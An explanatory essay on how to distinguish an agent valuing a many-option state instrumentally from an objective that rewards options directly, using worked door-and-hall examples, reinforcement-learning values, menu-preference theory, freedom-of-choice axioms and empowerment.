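# High state value and the preference for keeping options open: how to tell them apart

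## Two reasons an agent may choose the state with more options

An agent keeps its options open when it moves to a state from which it can reach many outcomes rather than one from which it can reach fewer. An "agent" here is anything that chooses actions based on a goal, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. Economists study such choices as "preference for flexibility". Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers study them because many expect capable AI systems to behave this way.

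An agent may choose the state with more options for either of two reasons. The state may have a high value because one of the outcomes reachable from it serves the agent's goal well. Or the agent may have a direct preference for options, meaning that its objective gives weight to the set of options itself, beyond the value of whichever option the agent will take. Someone watching the agent move often cannot tell which reason explains the choice.

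### The room and the hall

An agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to a room that offers only outcome *a*, and the right door leads to a hall that offers *a*, *b* and *c*. The agent cannot come back after going through a door, and it takes exactly one of the outcomes on the other side. It values *a* at 6, *b* at 10 and *c* at 3.

Suppose first that it is a *goal agent*, which knows its goal and values a set of options by the best member:

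- room: max{6} = 6
- hall: max{6, 10, 3} = 10

It enters the hall and takes *b*. A *counting agent* ranks sets by the number of options in them and then picks its favourite from the set it has. The room scores 1 and the hall scores 3, so the counting agent also enters the hall and takes *b*. An observer who gave the two explanations even odds beforehand should still do so after watching the whole episode, because both explanations predicted every step.

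The example has two more agents. The *uncertain agent* will learn what *a*, *b* and *c* are worth to it only after going through a door. It enters the hall because whichever of the three it turns out to want will be there. The *mixed agent* adds a bonus for each extra option to the value of the best one. With a bonus of 1, the room is worth 6 to it and the hall is worth 10 + 2 = 12.

The choice of door is so uninformative partly because the hall contains everything the room contains. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, works with agents that maximise expected utility, the value of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. For such an agent, adding options to a set can never lower the value of the best one, though it may not raise it. Suppose an observer has no idea what a goal agent wants and treats all six rankings of *a*, *b* and *c* as equally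 likely. In four of them, *b* or *c* comes first and the hall is strictly better. In the other two, *a* comes first and the agent is indifferent between the doors. A goal agent picked at random will therefore tend to choose the hall, even though it has no preference for keeping options open.

### States, rewards and values

Most of the vocabulary for such cases comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. A *state* is the agent's situation at one moment, including everything that affects what can happen next. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (Turner, 2019) gives the example of the video game Pac-Man, where the state is the game screen. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model here. It consists of a list of states, a list of actions,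 and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and action alone. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as taking the right-hand door. An *outcome* is the end result of a course of action.

The *option set*, or menu, of a state is the set of outcomes the agent can still bring about from there. It is {*a*} in the room and {*a*, *b*, *c*} in the hall.

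A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, which defines what the agent is trying to get. If the three outcomes count as final states, the goal agent's reward function assigns them 6, 10 and 3, and assigns 0 to being at the doors, in the room or in the hall. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The goal agent's policy might be "at the doors, go right; in the room, take *a*; in the hall, take *b*", and the same policy works for the counting agent too. So two agents with different objectives can have exactly the same policy, including what they would do in states they never visit.

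*Discounting* makes later rewards count for less. With a discount rate of one half, a reward one step away counts for half of what it would count for now, and a reward two steps away counts for a quarter. If the two doors are equally far from the outcomes, discounting reduces both values by the same proportion and doesn't change the choice. If the hall is one step further away, the choice depends on the discount rate. At 0.9, *b* is worth 9 against 6 for the nearby *a*, so the goal agent still goes to the hall. At 0.5, *b* is worth only 5, so the agent goes into the room. It prefers the larger set only when the discounted value of *b* is higher than the value of *a*.

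The most important distinction is between reward and value. A reward belongs to a state directly. The *value* of a state is the best result, by the agent's own goal, that the agent can expect if it acts well from there on (formally, this is calculated backwards from the final states). For the goal agent, the hall has a reward of 0 and a value of 10, all of which comes from *b*. The mixed agent credits the hall with 2 units that do not come from any outcome.

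The reward function that developers use to train an AI system may not be the objective that the trained system pursues. In May 2023, Turner added a note to his own essay in which he stood by its narrow technical claims but called its picture of reward functions in reinforcement learning "cripplingly unrealistic". The example of the room and the hall avoids this problem by stipulating what each agent pursues, but with a real system someone has to find out.

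### Means and ends

Philosophers have older terms for the same distinction. Something has *instrumental value* for an agent when the agent values it as a means to something else, and *final value* (many writers on AI say "terminal") when the agent values it for its own sake. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, observes that English speakers use "want" for both, which blurs the distinction. A man can say he wants to save his sister's life and wants to give her penicillin, but he wants to give her the penicillin only because he believes it will cure her. If he came to believe it would kill her, he would fight to keep it away from her.

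Yudkowsky makes the point precise with a small decision procedure. It assigns a utility of 1 to the outcome in which the man's sister lives and 0 to the outcome in which she dies. It then assigns each action an expected utility equal to her chance of survival, which is 0.9 if he injects her with the drug and 0.3 if he does not. Utilities and expected utilities are easy to confuse because both are plain numbers. Yudkowsky compares this confusion to a type error in programming, where a program supplies one kind of data in a place that requires another. The injection scores 0.9 because of what the man expects it to do for his sister, not because he values injections themselves.

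Something with only instrumental value loses that value when it can no longer lead to the goal. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a shopper has pocketed his car keys to drive to a supermarket for chocolate when he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the chocolate there. The trip, the car and the keys are then no use to him for getting it. Similarly, if *b* is destroyed before the agent chooses, the hall offers only *a* and *c*, the best of which is worth 6, the same as the room. The goal agent then has no reason to prefer the hall, but the counting agent still does, because the hall offers two options and the room offers one.

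An agent can reliably seek something without having it among its final values, because it can plan its way to food, or to a hall, from the goal that the food or the hall serves. Yudkowsky gives the example of an imagined agent that cares only about its genetic fitness. Some people suppose that it would starve unless its designer added a separate final value for eating. Yet the same people open car doors every day without valuing open car doors for their own sake, and they don't expect to be stuck outside because they lack that value.

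He adds that working out every consequence afresh takes effort, so a real planner may store the conclusion that some kind of state is usually good and rely on it later. This shortcut is sound only where that pattern holds, and a sensible planner drops it elsewhere. A planner that has stored "places with many options are good" and fails to drop it will keep entering halls that contain nothing it wants. It would then look like a counting agent, even though it first valued options as a means and its goal doesn't include them.

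### Three claims in one phrase

"It keeps its options open" can express any of three claims about an agent. The goal agent and the counting agent show that they are separate:

| Claim | What it asserts | Goal agent | Counting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The agent goes to states with many options | True: it enters the hall | True: it enters the hall |
| Valuation | The agent assigns those states a high value | True: 10 against 6 | True: 3 against 1 |
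| Objective | The agent's objective counts having options as good in itself | False | True |

In the goal agent's column, both behaviour and valuation favour the hall, but the objective only assigns a number to each of three outcomes and has no term for how many outcomes there are. So an agent can choose a state with more options, and value it more highly, without having an objective that rewards keeping options open.

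The behaviour claim does not imply the valuation claim. An agent may go right because it always does, or because it tossed a coin. A preference for options does not imply the behaviour either. If the mixed agent, with its bonus of 1, chooses between a set that holds only *b* and a set that holds *a* and *c*, the first is worth 10 and the second 6 + 1 = 7. The agent takes the smaller set even though it has a real preference for options.

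*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. The paper's measure POWER, an average of a state's optimal value over many reward functions, describes how useful a state is across goals. Turner's essay gives a small example. An agent can take candy now, or wait and then choose between a chocolate bar and a hug from a friend. Every state gets a random reward between 0 and 1. If the agent hardly cares about the future, waiting is better half of the time. If it cares a great deal about where it ends up, waiting is better under two thirds of the reward functions, because two of the three final states can be reached only by waiting. Unlike in the hall, the larger set of options leaves out something in the smaller one, the candy, so waiting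 is a mistake for the remaining third of goals.

This result does not require a reward for having choices. Turner writes that strategies of this kind are "unrelated to terminal preferences", and he expects most agents to use up their options, as consumers earn money to spend it. The goal agent does this when it takes *b* and gives up *a* and *c*. This behavior does not distinguish it from the counting agent, which also takes *b* once it has secured the bigger set.

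People who call open options a convergent instrumental goal, meaning something useful for a very wide range of further goals, usually have the valuation claim in mind. Tarsney lists keeping one's options open among the goals that researchers have proposed for this status. He also points out that an agent may accept a loss or a risk to reach a position with more options. Such a sacrifice therefore doesn't show that the agent values options for their own sake. The goal agent would give up as much as 4 units to enter the hall. If the right-hand door had some chance of leading to an outcome worth 0, the agent would still take it as long as that chance stayed below 40 per cent, the point at which the door's expected value falls from 10 to 6. The agent would do this only to reach its goal, though an onlooker might well think it loved open options.

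Some systems are designed to have keeping options open as their objective. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) proposes empowerment as a utility function that refers to no external task. Empowerment is roughly the amount of information an agent's actions can carry into what it later senses. The paper applies it to a standard exercise, a cart with a pole hinged on top, in which the programmer normally sets the goal of keeping the pole upright. Here that goal was left out, and the system maximised only empowerment. The paper introduces empowerment through a simpler quantity, mobility, which is the number of distinct actions open to an agent in a given situation. The counting agent is close to a mobility maximiser.

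A designer can have instrumental reasons for giving a system an objective that treats options as an end. Klyubin and colleagues motivate their proposal with sugar for a bacterium, social rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person, all of which help them get other things. They also note that mobility is a strong rule of thumb in the board game Othello, where the player's aim is to win. The system itself still pursues options as an end, even if the designer chose that objective for instrumental reasons.

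The difference matters for AI because the three claims require different responses. If a system enters the hall only to get *b*, its designers can remove the incentive by putting *b* in the room too, but a system whose objective rewards having more options will still prefer the hall. Showing that a system has no such objective does not show that it will stay out of the hall, since it may still go there to get *b*.

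## How a single goal gives value to a state with many options

The goal agent gives the hall a value of 10, although its reward function assigns no reward for being there. It calculates this value by *backward induction*, which means working out what it would do at the last choice it could face, using that answer to evaluate the choice before it, and so on back to the present.

### Working backwards through a decision tree

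A decision tree diagrams a problem in which an agent makes a series of choices. Tarsney's trees have choice nodes, where the agent picks a branch; chance nodes, where each branch has a fixed probability; and final outcomes. Whatever can still happen after a given node forms a *subtree*. The room and the hall are both subtrees of the tree that starts at the doors.

Backward induction needs three rules:

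- A final outcome is worth whatever the agent's goal assigns to it.
- A chance node is worth the average of its branches, weighted by their probabilities.
- A choice node is worth as much as its best branch.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that someone will remove *b* from the hall before the agent arrives, and the agent will see on entering whether *b* is still there. The hall now begins with a chance node. The agent will take *b* and get 10 if it is there, and otherwise take *a* and get 6. The hall is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2, and the agent still prefers it to the room.

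Tarsney's definition gives the same number by a different calculation. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at every choice node, and each strategy produces a lottery, meaning a probability for each final outcome. The value of a subtree is the highest expected utility among its lotteries. In the hall, the agent has six strategies that don't involve tossing a coin, because it could take any of three things if *b* is there and either of two if not. The best strategy is "take *b* if possible, otherwise *a*", which has an expected utility of 9.2.

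In this version of the hall, *a* is useful as a fallback. Without it, the agent would sometimes have to settle for *c*, and the hall would be worth only 8.6. With *a* available, the agent would not choose *c* in either case, so *c* is an unused option and removing it leaves the value at 9.2.

The calculation assumes that the agent will make the later choice itself and make it well. Tarsney assumes that his agents are certain their utilities will not change and that they will keep maximising expected utility. Foster (2010) considers what happens when someone else picks, in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, a survey of ways to measure how much opportunity a set of options gives a person. In the original hall, where *b* is certain to be there, a random pick would give the agent 6.33 on average, and removing *c* would raise this to 8. If an enemy picked, the agent would get 3 in the hall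 and do better in the room. Extra options can therefore make an agent worse off when it does not control the final choice.

### The same value as visits times rewards

A decision tree ends, but an agent in a Markov decision process may be able to revisit the same states forever, so there may be no last choice to start from. Turner and colleagues define value in a way that does not need one.

Take a starting state and a policy, and follow the policy forward. Discount each visit to a state in the same way as a reward, so that a visit two steps from now counts as the square of the discount rate. If a visit is uncertain, multiply by its probability. Adding these numbers up for each state gives the policy's discounted visits. The value of the starting state is then:

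value of a state = the maximum, over all policies, of the sum of (discounted visits to each state × reward of that state)

Suppose *b* is certain to be in the hall, the discount rate is 0.9 and the agent collects the reward for an outcome once. If the agent goes right and takes *b*, the discounted visit counts are 1 for the doors, 0.9 for the hall and 0.81 for *b*. Of these three states, only *b* carries a reward, so the policy is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. Policies that end in *a* are worth 4.86, whichever door the agent uses, and the policy that ends in *c* is worth 2.43. The value of standing at the doors is the maximum, 8.1.

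Working backwards gives the same answer. By the Bellman equation, a state's value equals its own reward plus the discount rate times the expected value of the next state under the best action. Outcome *b* is worth 10, so the hall is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the doors are worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. In an environment with loops, the equation has to hold at every state at once.

Turner and colleagues define an option as a pattern of visits to states over the agent's whole future. Some options are of no special use for any goal. In one of their examples, an agent can stay in either of two states or alternate between them. Alternating is never the only best policy, because the agent could do at least as well by staying in whichever state has the higher reward. Outcome *c*, by contrast, might be what an agent with another goal wants most, even though the goal agent has no use for it.

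### The goal agent ranks option sets too

It is tempting to say that the goal agent ranks outcomes and the counting agent ranks sets of options. But every state the goal agent can enter comes with an option set, so when it ranks the states it also ranks the sets. Three outcomes can form seven sets (leaving out the empty one), and both agents can rank all of them:

| Option set | Goal agent | Counting agent |
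|---|---|---|
| {*a*, *b*, *c*} | 10 | 3 |
| {*a*, *b*} | 10 | 2 |
| {*b*, *c*} | 10 | 2 |
| {*a*, *c*} | 6 | 2 |
| {*b*} | 10 | 1 |
| {*a*} | 6 | 1 |
| {*c*} | 3 | 1 |

The difference is in how the agent ranks the sets. For the goal agent, the four sets that contain *b* tie for first place, no matter how many other options they contain. Economists call this an *indirect utility* ranking, in which one set ranks at least as high as another if it contains an option at least as good as every option in the other. Tyson (2017) writes in *Rationalizability of menu preferences* that "a menu is as good as the best meal it contains".

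Such rankings have a defining property, which Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, used as a benchmark:

If A is at least as good as B, then A is exactly as good as A and B together.

The rule holds for the goal agent because the best option in the combined set is the better of the two sets' best options, and A already contains an option that good. Kreps was interested in people who break the rule, who can strictly prefer two sets combined to either one alone. The counting agent breaks it by ranking {*a*} and {*b*} equally, since each has one option, but ranking {*a*, *b*} above both.

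The converse also holds. Lahiri (2018), in *Indirect Utility Reflecting Anxiety and Flexibility of Choice*, restates an earlier theorem about complete and consistent rankings of the sets that can be formed from a finite list of options. Such a ranking is an indirect utility ranking if and only if it meets two conditions. A set must be at least as good as each of its subsets, and if A is at least as good as B, then A must be at least as good as A and B combined. These conditions are enough because they reduce any set to its best member. For example, if {*b*} is at least as good as {*a*} and {*c*}, then {*b*} is exactly as good as {*a*, *b*}, which by the same reasoning is exactly as good as {*a*, *b*, *c*}.

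Lahiri calls it a "common misconception" that research on indirect utility and research on freedom of choice are about the same thing. The two look alike mathematically because both rank sets, and both can do so by counting. Foster shows that one can represent the goal agent's ranking by counting the outcomes that a set's best member beats or equals, including itself. The set {*b*} then scores 3, because *b* is at least as good as all three outcomes. The counting agent would give the same set a score of 1, because it has only one member.

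An observer may never see an agent compare A with A and B together, so Tyson gives a condition for incomplete data. If an agent strictly prefers one menu to each of several others, it must also strictly prefer that menu to any menu whose options all appear in those others. His example is a consumer who owns one unit of each of two goods and can trade them at various prices. Everything the consumer can afford at a price ratio of one half is also affordable at a ratio of either one or one quarter. A consumer who prefers trading at a ratio of two to trading at one or at one quarter must therefore also prefer it to trading at one half. If the consumer has those preferences but ranks one half above two, no fixed ranking of the goods can explain the choices. Even when a ranking of menus passes this test, an observer cannot tell from it what the consumer wants, because quite different utility functions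 can fit the same ranking. Tyson gives two that do.

### What one more option is worth

For the goal agent, the value of an option depends on what else is in the set. Adding *a* to an empty room raises its value from 0 to 6, if getting nothing counts as 0. Adding *a* to a set containing only *c* raises the value from 3 to 6. Adding it to a set that already contains *b* changes nothing, as long as *b* is certain to be available. Adding a second outcome worth 10 to that set would also change nothing. Lahiri defines two variants of the ranking that do depend on the number of top options, one favouring the set with more of them and the other favouring the set with fewer.

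The goal agent also prefers one better option to any number of worse ones. It would choose a room containing only *b* over a warehouse with a hundred outcomes worth 9 each. If someone added an outcome worth 11 to the warehouse, the agent would choose the warehouse and ignore the other hundred outcomes.

Extra options never hurt this agent if choosing among them takes no effort, but real choices often take effort. Foster notes that the case for larger sets assumes that the extra effort of deciding does not outweigh the benefit. Lahiri recounts an experiment in which shoppers could taste jams and buy a jar at a discount. With six varieties on the table, 30 per cent of the customers bought a jar. With 24, more people came to the table but only 3 per cent bought one. One possible explanation is that choosing among 24 jams takes effort, and the value of the best jam does not reflect that effort.

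### A corridor with one exit

A longer route can also make the larger set a worse choice. Suppose a corridor runs from the doors straight to *b* and has no other exit. The agent can reach *b* in one step through the corridor or in two steps through the hall. With *b* certain to be there and a discount rate of 0.9, the two routes are worth:

- corridor: 0.9 × 10 = 9
- hall: 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1

The goal agent takes the corridor. It gives up *a* and *c*, but it would not have chosen either of them. The counting agent enters the hall because the hall has three options and the corridor has one.

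The agent prefers the corridor at any discount rate between 0 and 1, and the routes tie only if it does not discount at all. In Turner and colleagues' model, an agent can stay in a final state and collect its reward at every step. With a rate of 0.9, this would multiply both values by ten, to 90 and 81, and the agent would make the same choice.

The corridor example is consistent with the table of seven sets, in which {*b*} and {*a*, *b*, *c*} tie, because the table leaves out time. Once the agent discounts, *b* after one step and *b* after two steps are different outcomes with different values. The corridor offers one outcome worth 9, while the hall offers three worth 4.86, 8.1 and 2.43. The agent still values each set by its best member, so it prefers the corridor. It would prefer the hall only if the hall had an outcome with a reward above about 11.1, so adding even a hundred outcomes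 with a reward of 11 would not change its choice.

Uncertainty about *b* can reverse the choice. Suppose again that there is a 20 per cent chance that *b* will have gone by the time the agent arrives, whichever route it takes. The agent would then find nothing at the end of the corridor, so that route is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2. In the hall it could fall back on *a*, so that route is worth 0.81 × 9.2, or about 7.45. The agent now enters the hall, as it would whenever the chance of losing *b* was above about 16 per cent. Its beliefs about *b* have changed, but its goal is the same. The second calculation averages the value of the best available option over the circumstances the agent might meet. This average is called *expected indirect utility*.

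### What it means to value flexible states highly

Tarsney writes that an agent of this kind "chooses based on a fixed ranking of subtrees". That ranking doesn't depend on which alternatives are available, the rest of the tree or the agent's past choices. If the goal agent prefers the hall to the room, opening a third door will not reverse that preference, although it may reveal something better than both.

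A state's number shows little about how highly the agent values that state unless we compare it with the numbers for other states, such as the hall's 10 with the room's 6. Tarsney points out that one can rescale utilities to run from 0 to 1 without loss of generality. In the tree without discounting, this would turn 10, 6 and 3 into 1, about 0.43 and 0, and the agent would make all the same choices, including choices between lotteries.

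The statement "the agent values the hall highly" is therefore incomplete without a comparison state. The agent values the hall more than the room, the same as a room that contains only *b* and, with discounting, less than the corridor. Turner and colleagues also treat power-seeking as relative, so an agent that stays alive with some options open seeks more power than one that dies, but less than one that keeps as many options open as possible.

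The claim also depends on the agent's goal, since an agent that most wanted *a* would be indifferent between the room and the hall. Averaging over many goals does not remove this dependence, because someone has to choose each goal's weight. Turner and colleagues note that their measure, POWER, is highest in a particular dead-end state if all the weight goes to the goal of being there.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that which action is most POWER-seeking also depends on the discount rate. At a rate of 0, if actions have deterministic results and each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, the most POWER-seeking action leads to the state with the most immediate successors. At a rate of 1, no action is more POWER-seeking than staying put.

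Even with all of this specified, one has to compare a flexible state with a version that contains only its best option to find out how much the flexibility contributes, because a high value alone does not show this. When *b* is certain to be there, the hall and {*b*} are both worth 10, so the other options contribute nothing. When there is a 20 per cent chance of losing *b*, the hall is worth 9.2 and {*b*} is worth 8 before discounting. The difference of 1.2 comes from being able to take *a* instead.

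## Objectives that rank option sets directly

Removing *a* and *c* from a hall where *b* was certain to be available would still be a loss for the counting agent, but not for the goal agent. Economists and philosophers studied rankings like the counting agent's before anyone built a machine with such an objective. They wanted to measure how much freedom of choice a set of options gives a person, rather than how good the best option is.

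### Three axioms that lead to counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, start from three axioms about the freedom that sets of options offer:

- Any two sets with one option each offer the same freedom, whatever the options are.
- A set with two options offers more freedom than a set with only one of those two.
- Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing one that they share, never changes how the sets compare.

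They prove that only one transitive ranking satisfies all three, and it ranks sets by the number of options. (A ranking is transitive if A is at least as good as C whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C.)

The three outcomes in the hall are enough to show why. By the first axiom, {*a*}, {*b*} and {*c*} tie. Adding *c* to both {*a*} and {*b*} preserves their tie, so {*a*, *c*} ties with {*b*, *c*}. Adding *b* to {*a*} and {*c*} likewise gives a tie between {*a*, *b*} and {*b*, *c*}, so all three pairs tie. By the second axiom, {*a*, *b*} ranks above {*b*}, so every pair ranks above every single option. Finally, adding *c* to {*a*, *b*} and to {*b*} puts the full set above {*b*, *c*}, and therefore above every pair. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) extends this reasoning to sets of any finite size.

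The goal agent violates all three axioms. It prefers {*b*} to {*a*}, although each has one option. It is indifferent between {*b*, *c*} and {*b*}. It prefers {*a*} to {*c*}, but adding *b* to both sets makes it indifferent between them.

Foster weakens the axioms one at a time to find out which one the result depends on most. If the second axiom requires only that an extra option does not reduce freedom, two rankings remain, counting and a ranking in which all sets tie. If the third axiom also covers only adding options and not removing them, the axioms allow rankings that count up to some limit and then stop. With a limit of two, for example, the hall would tie with {*a*, *b*}, and both would rank above the room. All of these rankings ignore what the options are, because the first axiom treats all single options alike. Foster thinks that counting is reasonable for someone who knows only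 how many options there are, but hard to defend for someone who also knows the agent's preferences. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting a "naive principle".

### Why a bad option may add nothing

The economist Amartya Sen objected to the axioms with an example that Barberà and colleagues quote. In one case he may only hop home from his office on one leg, and in the other he may only walk home normally. Each set has one option, so the first axiom ranks them equally. Sen finds this absurd, since he would choose to walk. A similar argument applies to the second axiom, because being allowed to hop adds nothing worthwhile for someone who may already walk.

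Sen makes the same point about a buyer who can already have a certain car and is then also offered a similar one with a defective gearbox. Gustafsson (2019) reports in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* that Sen thinks the buyer could reasonably judge her opportunities to be no better and no worse than before.

These examples suggest that counting options is a poor account of why people value freedom. A counting agent is still possible, since a programmer could easily write an objective that gives a point for the car with the broken gearbox.

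Counting options also requires deciding which ones are separate. Ten nearly identical cars may offer less freedom than three very different ones, so in *Freedom of choice*, Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) proposes comparing the range of the options in each set instead of their number. Counting can't usefully compare infinite sets, and economists usually assume that the set of bundles of goods a consumer can afford is infinite. Barberà and colleagues describe an extension of the counting approach that can rank such sets by volume.

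### Counting what a reasonable person might choose

One way to answer Sen is to count only the options that someone might have good reason to choose. Under a test Peter Jones and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, an option is *significant* in a set if some reasonable person in the agent's position would strictly prefer it to every other option in the set. The agent's own tastes don't determine whether an option is significant, but someone has to decide who counts as reasonable.

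In later work that Barberà and colleagues summarise, Pattanaik and Xu build a similar idea into a counting rule. They count an option only if it is a best member of the set by at least one reasonable ranking. Suppose reasonable people disagree about whether *a* or *b* is better but all put *c* last. The hall then scores 2, the same as {*a*, *b*}, so adding *c* does not raise the score. But {*c*} still scores 1, the same as {*a*}, because the only option in a set is always the best one. A variant of the rule avoids this. When it compares two sets, it leaves out any option that every reasonable person would rank below something in the other set. Under this variant, {*a*} scores 1 and {*c*} scores 0.

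In *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, Puppe and Xu rank option sets by their essential options, without using an outside standard of reasonableness. An option is *essential* in a set if removing it would lower the set's freedom. To compare two sets, they combine them, find the options that are essential in the combined set, and count how many of those each original set contains. If every option is essential in every set, this ranking is the same as the counting agent's. If each set has exactly one essential option, and an option that is essential in a set stays essential in any subset that contains it, the method ranks sets by their best member, as the goal agent does.

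Between these extremes, the rule can produce a cycle. One example involves three ordinary cars with different merits, an excellent car that makes all three pointless, and two bicycles that someone might want in any case. The three ordinary cars beat the two bicycles by 3 to 2, and the two bicycles beat the excellent car by 2 to 1. But the excellent car beats the three ordinary cars by 1 to 0, because none of them is essential once the excellent car is available. Puppe and Xu give an abstract example with this structure. No state values could represent such a ranking, since each of the three sets would need a higher value than the next one in the cycle.

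### The mixed agent: quality plus number

The mixed agent avoids circles by assigning every set a number:

value of a set = value of its best option + 1 × (number of options − 1)

The bonus of 1 for each option beyond the first is only a stipulation, and a larger bonus can change the ranking:

| Option set | Bonus of 1 | Bonus of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| {*a*, *b*, *c*} | 12 | 20 |
| {*a*, *b*} | 11 | 15 |
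| {*b*, *c*} | 11 | 15 |
| {*b*} | 10 | 10 |
| {*a*, *c*} | 7 | 11 |
| {*a*} | 6 | 6 |
| {*c*} | 3 | 3 |

The order differs only for {*b*} and {*a*, *c*}, which swap places when the bonus passes 4. Foster describes two stricter ways to combine quality and number. An agent can rank sets by their best option and use the number of options only to break ties, or do the reverse. Over these seven sets, any positive bonus below 4 gives the same order as putting quality first, and any bonus above 4 gives the same order as putting number first. An observer who saw only choices among these sets could therefore learn only whether the bonus was above or below 4.

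With a fixed bonus for each extra option, the number of options in a large set can outweigh their quality. The mixed agent values {*b*} at 10 and the warehouse, which has a hundred outcomes worth 9 each, at 9 + 99 = 108. If the agent stopped counting after three options, it would value the warehouse at only 11.

Adding the same option to two sets can also reverse the mixed agent's preference between them, which never happens with the goal agent or the counting agent. The mixed agent prefers {*b*} to {*a*, *c*}, by 10 to 7. Adding an outcome worth 12 to both sets makes their best options equally good, so the agent then prefers the larger set, by 14 to 13.

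Once inside the hall, the mixed agent takes *b*, as the goal agent does. It has already received the bonus for the set, and the bonus is the same whichever option it takes.

### Gustafsson's paradox

Someone who gives options a bonus may think that freedom of choice really is valuable for its own sake. Gustafsson argues that it is not. He sets out five conditions that he thinks any such value would have to meet:

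- **Rational diversity.** If a rational person may prefer *x* to *y* and may also prefer *y* to *x*, a choice between them offers more valuable freedom than *x* alone.
- **Dominated options.** Adding options does not make the freedom more valuable if some option already in the set is one that any rational person must prefer to all the new ones.
- **Harmless expansion.** Adding options never makes the freedom less valuable.
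- **No-choice parity.** No set with only one option offers more valuable freedom than another set with only one option.
- **Transitivity.** The ranking of sets by how valuable their freedom is must be transitive.

He then imagines someone who might buy insurance, skip it or get it free. Rational people can disagree about buying and skipping, because buying reduces risk and skipping saves money. But any rational person must prefer free insurance to both. The contradiction follows in five steps:

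1. {free} and {buy, skip, free} offer equally valuable freedom. The larger set is no worse, by harmless expansion, and no better, by the condition on dominated options.
2. {buy, skip, free} is at least as good as {buy, skip}, by harmless expansion.
3. {buy, skip} is better than {buy}, by rational diversity.
4. So {free} is better than {buy}, by transitivity.
5. But {free} is not better than {buy}, by no-choice parity.

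Gustafsson rejects rational diversity, and with it the idea that freedom of choice has value for its own sake. Of the five conditions, only rational diversity implies that some option sets differ in this value. Without it, every set could have zero value of this kind, in which case options would matter only as a means to better outcomes.

Jones and Sugden had found a similar contradiction using stronger conditions. In their example, a prison stops locking its cells at night, but guards will shoot any prisoner who goes out. Their conditions imply that {stay, get shot} offers more valuable freedom than {get shot}. Gustafsson points out that a defender of freedom could deny this, because the prisoner may gain a better outcome but no more valuable freedom. Rational diversity is harder to deny because it applies only where a rational person could prefer either option.

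The ways of counting described above are all consistent in the insurance example, so each must break one of the conditions:

| What the ranking counts | {buy} | {buy, skip} | {buy, skip, free} | {free} | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All options | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Dominated options |
| Possible favourites | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Harmless expansion |

The variant that leaves out options worse than some option in the other set ranks {free} above {buy}, so it breaks no-choice parity. The mixed agent's bonus is the number of options minus one, so it breaks the same condition that counting all options does.

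A defender of intrinsic value could drop any of these three conditions, though Gustafsson has a reply in each case. The philosopher Thomas Hurka would drop the condition on dominated options. He thinks someone who picks the best of ten options exercises more agency than someone who has only that one, because the first person also turns down nine others. Gustafsson responds with the example of an employer who lets a worker take any lower salary she likes. She has more options than before, but he finds it implausible that being able to refuse a series of pay cuts has any value.

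He also defends the condition in two steps. The first step adds two more free policies to {free}, differing from the original only in ways no rational person would care about. This seems to add nothing of value. The second step makes those two policies worse until they become buying and skipping, which surely adds nothing of value either. So {buy, skip, free} is no better than {free}. The counting agent would reject the first step because it values duplicates.

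A defender who drops harmless expansion can say that offering free insurance turns a significant decision into a trivial one. Gustafsson supposes that the free policy is only very slightly better than whichever of the other two the person prefers. If offering it destroyed something of substantial value, the person would be worse off overall for having been given one more good option, and he thinks a liberal could hardly accept that.

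Sen seems to reject no-choice parity. He compares being ordered to read *Cymbeline*, which you would have chosen anyway, with being ordered to read a matinee idol's memoirs, which you would not. He thinks it absurd to say you are equally unfree in both cases. Gustafsson answers that you have no choice in either, so any difference must lie in some other kind of freedom.

Of these three, the condition on dominated options seems the easiest to give up. The resulting ranking is still transitive, extra options never make a set worse, and sets with no choice still tie. We would have to accept that refusing pay cuts has some value, which is odd but not contradictory. In any case, the paradox concerns what is valuable, not what an agent can pursue, so the counting agent has a consistent objective even if Gustafsson is right that what it pursues has no value of its own.

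### Empowerment

Researchers have given artificial agents objectives that reward options without asking whether any of them is worth choosing. The best known is empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues used to balance a pole on a cart. Its exact definition treats the connection between an agent's actions and its later observations as a communication channel. The *mutual information* between the two is the amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the observation. Empowerment is the *capacity* of the channel, the largest mutual information the agent could achieve by varying how often it takes each action:

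empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of distributing the agent's actions, of (uncertainty about the observation − uncertainty that remains once the action is known)

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, interprets this as a combination of variety and control. The first term is large when many different things could happen, and the second is small when the agent's action determines which one happens.

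In the hall, the agent has three actions, and each leads to a different outcome. If it takes them equally often, the uncertainty about the outcome is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and knowing the action removes all of it. The hall's empowerment is therefore 1.58 bits. The room has only one outcome, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. A room containing only *b* would also score 0, and the hall would still score 1.58 bits if a disaster replaced *b*.

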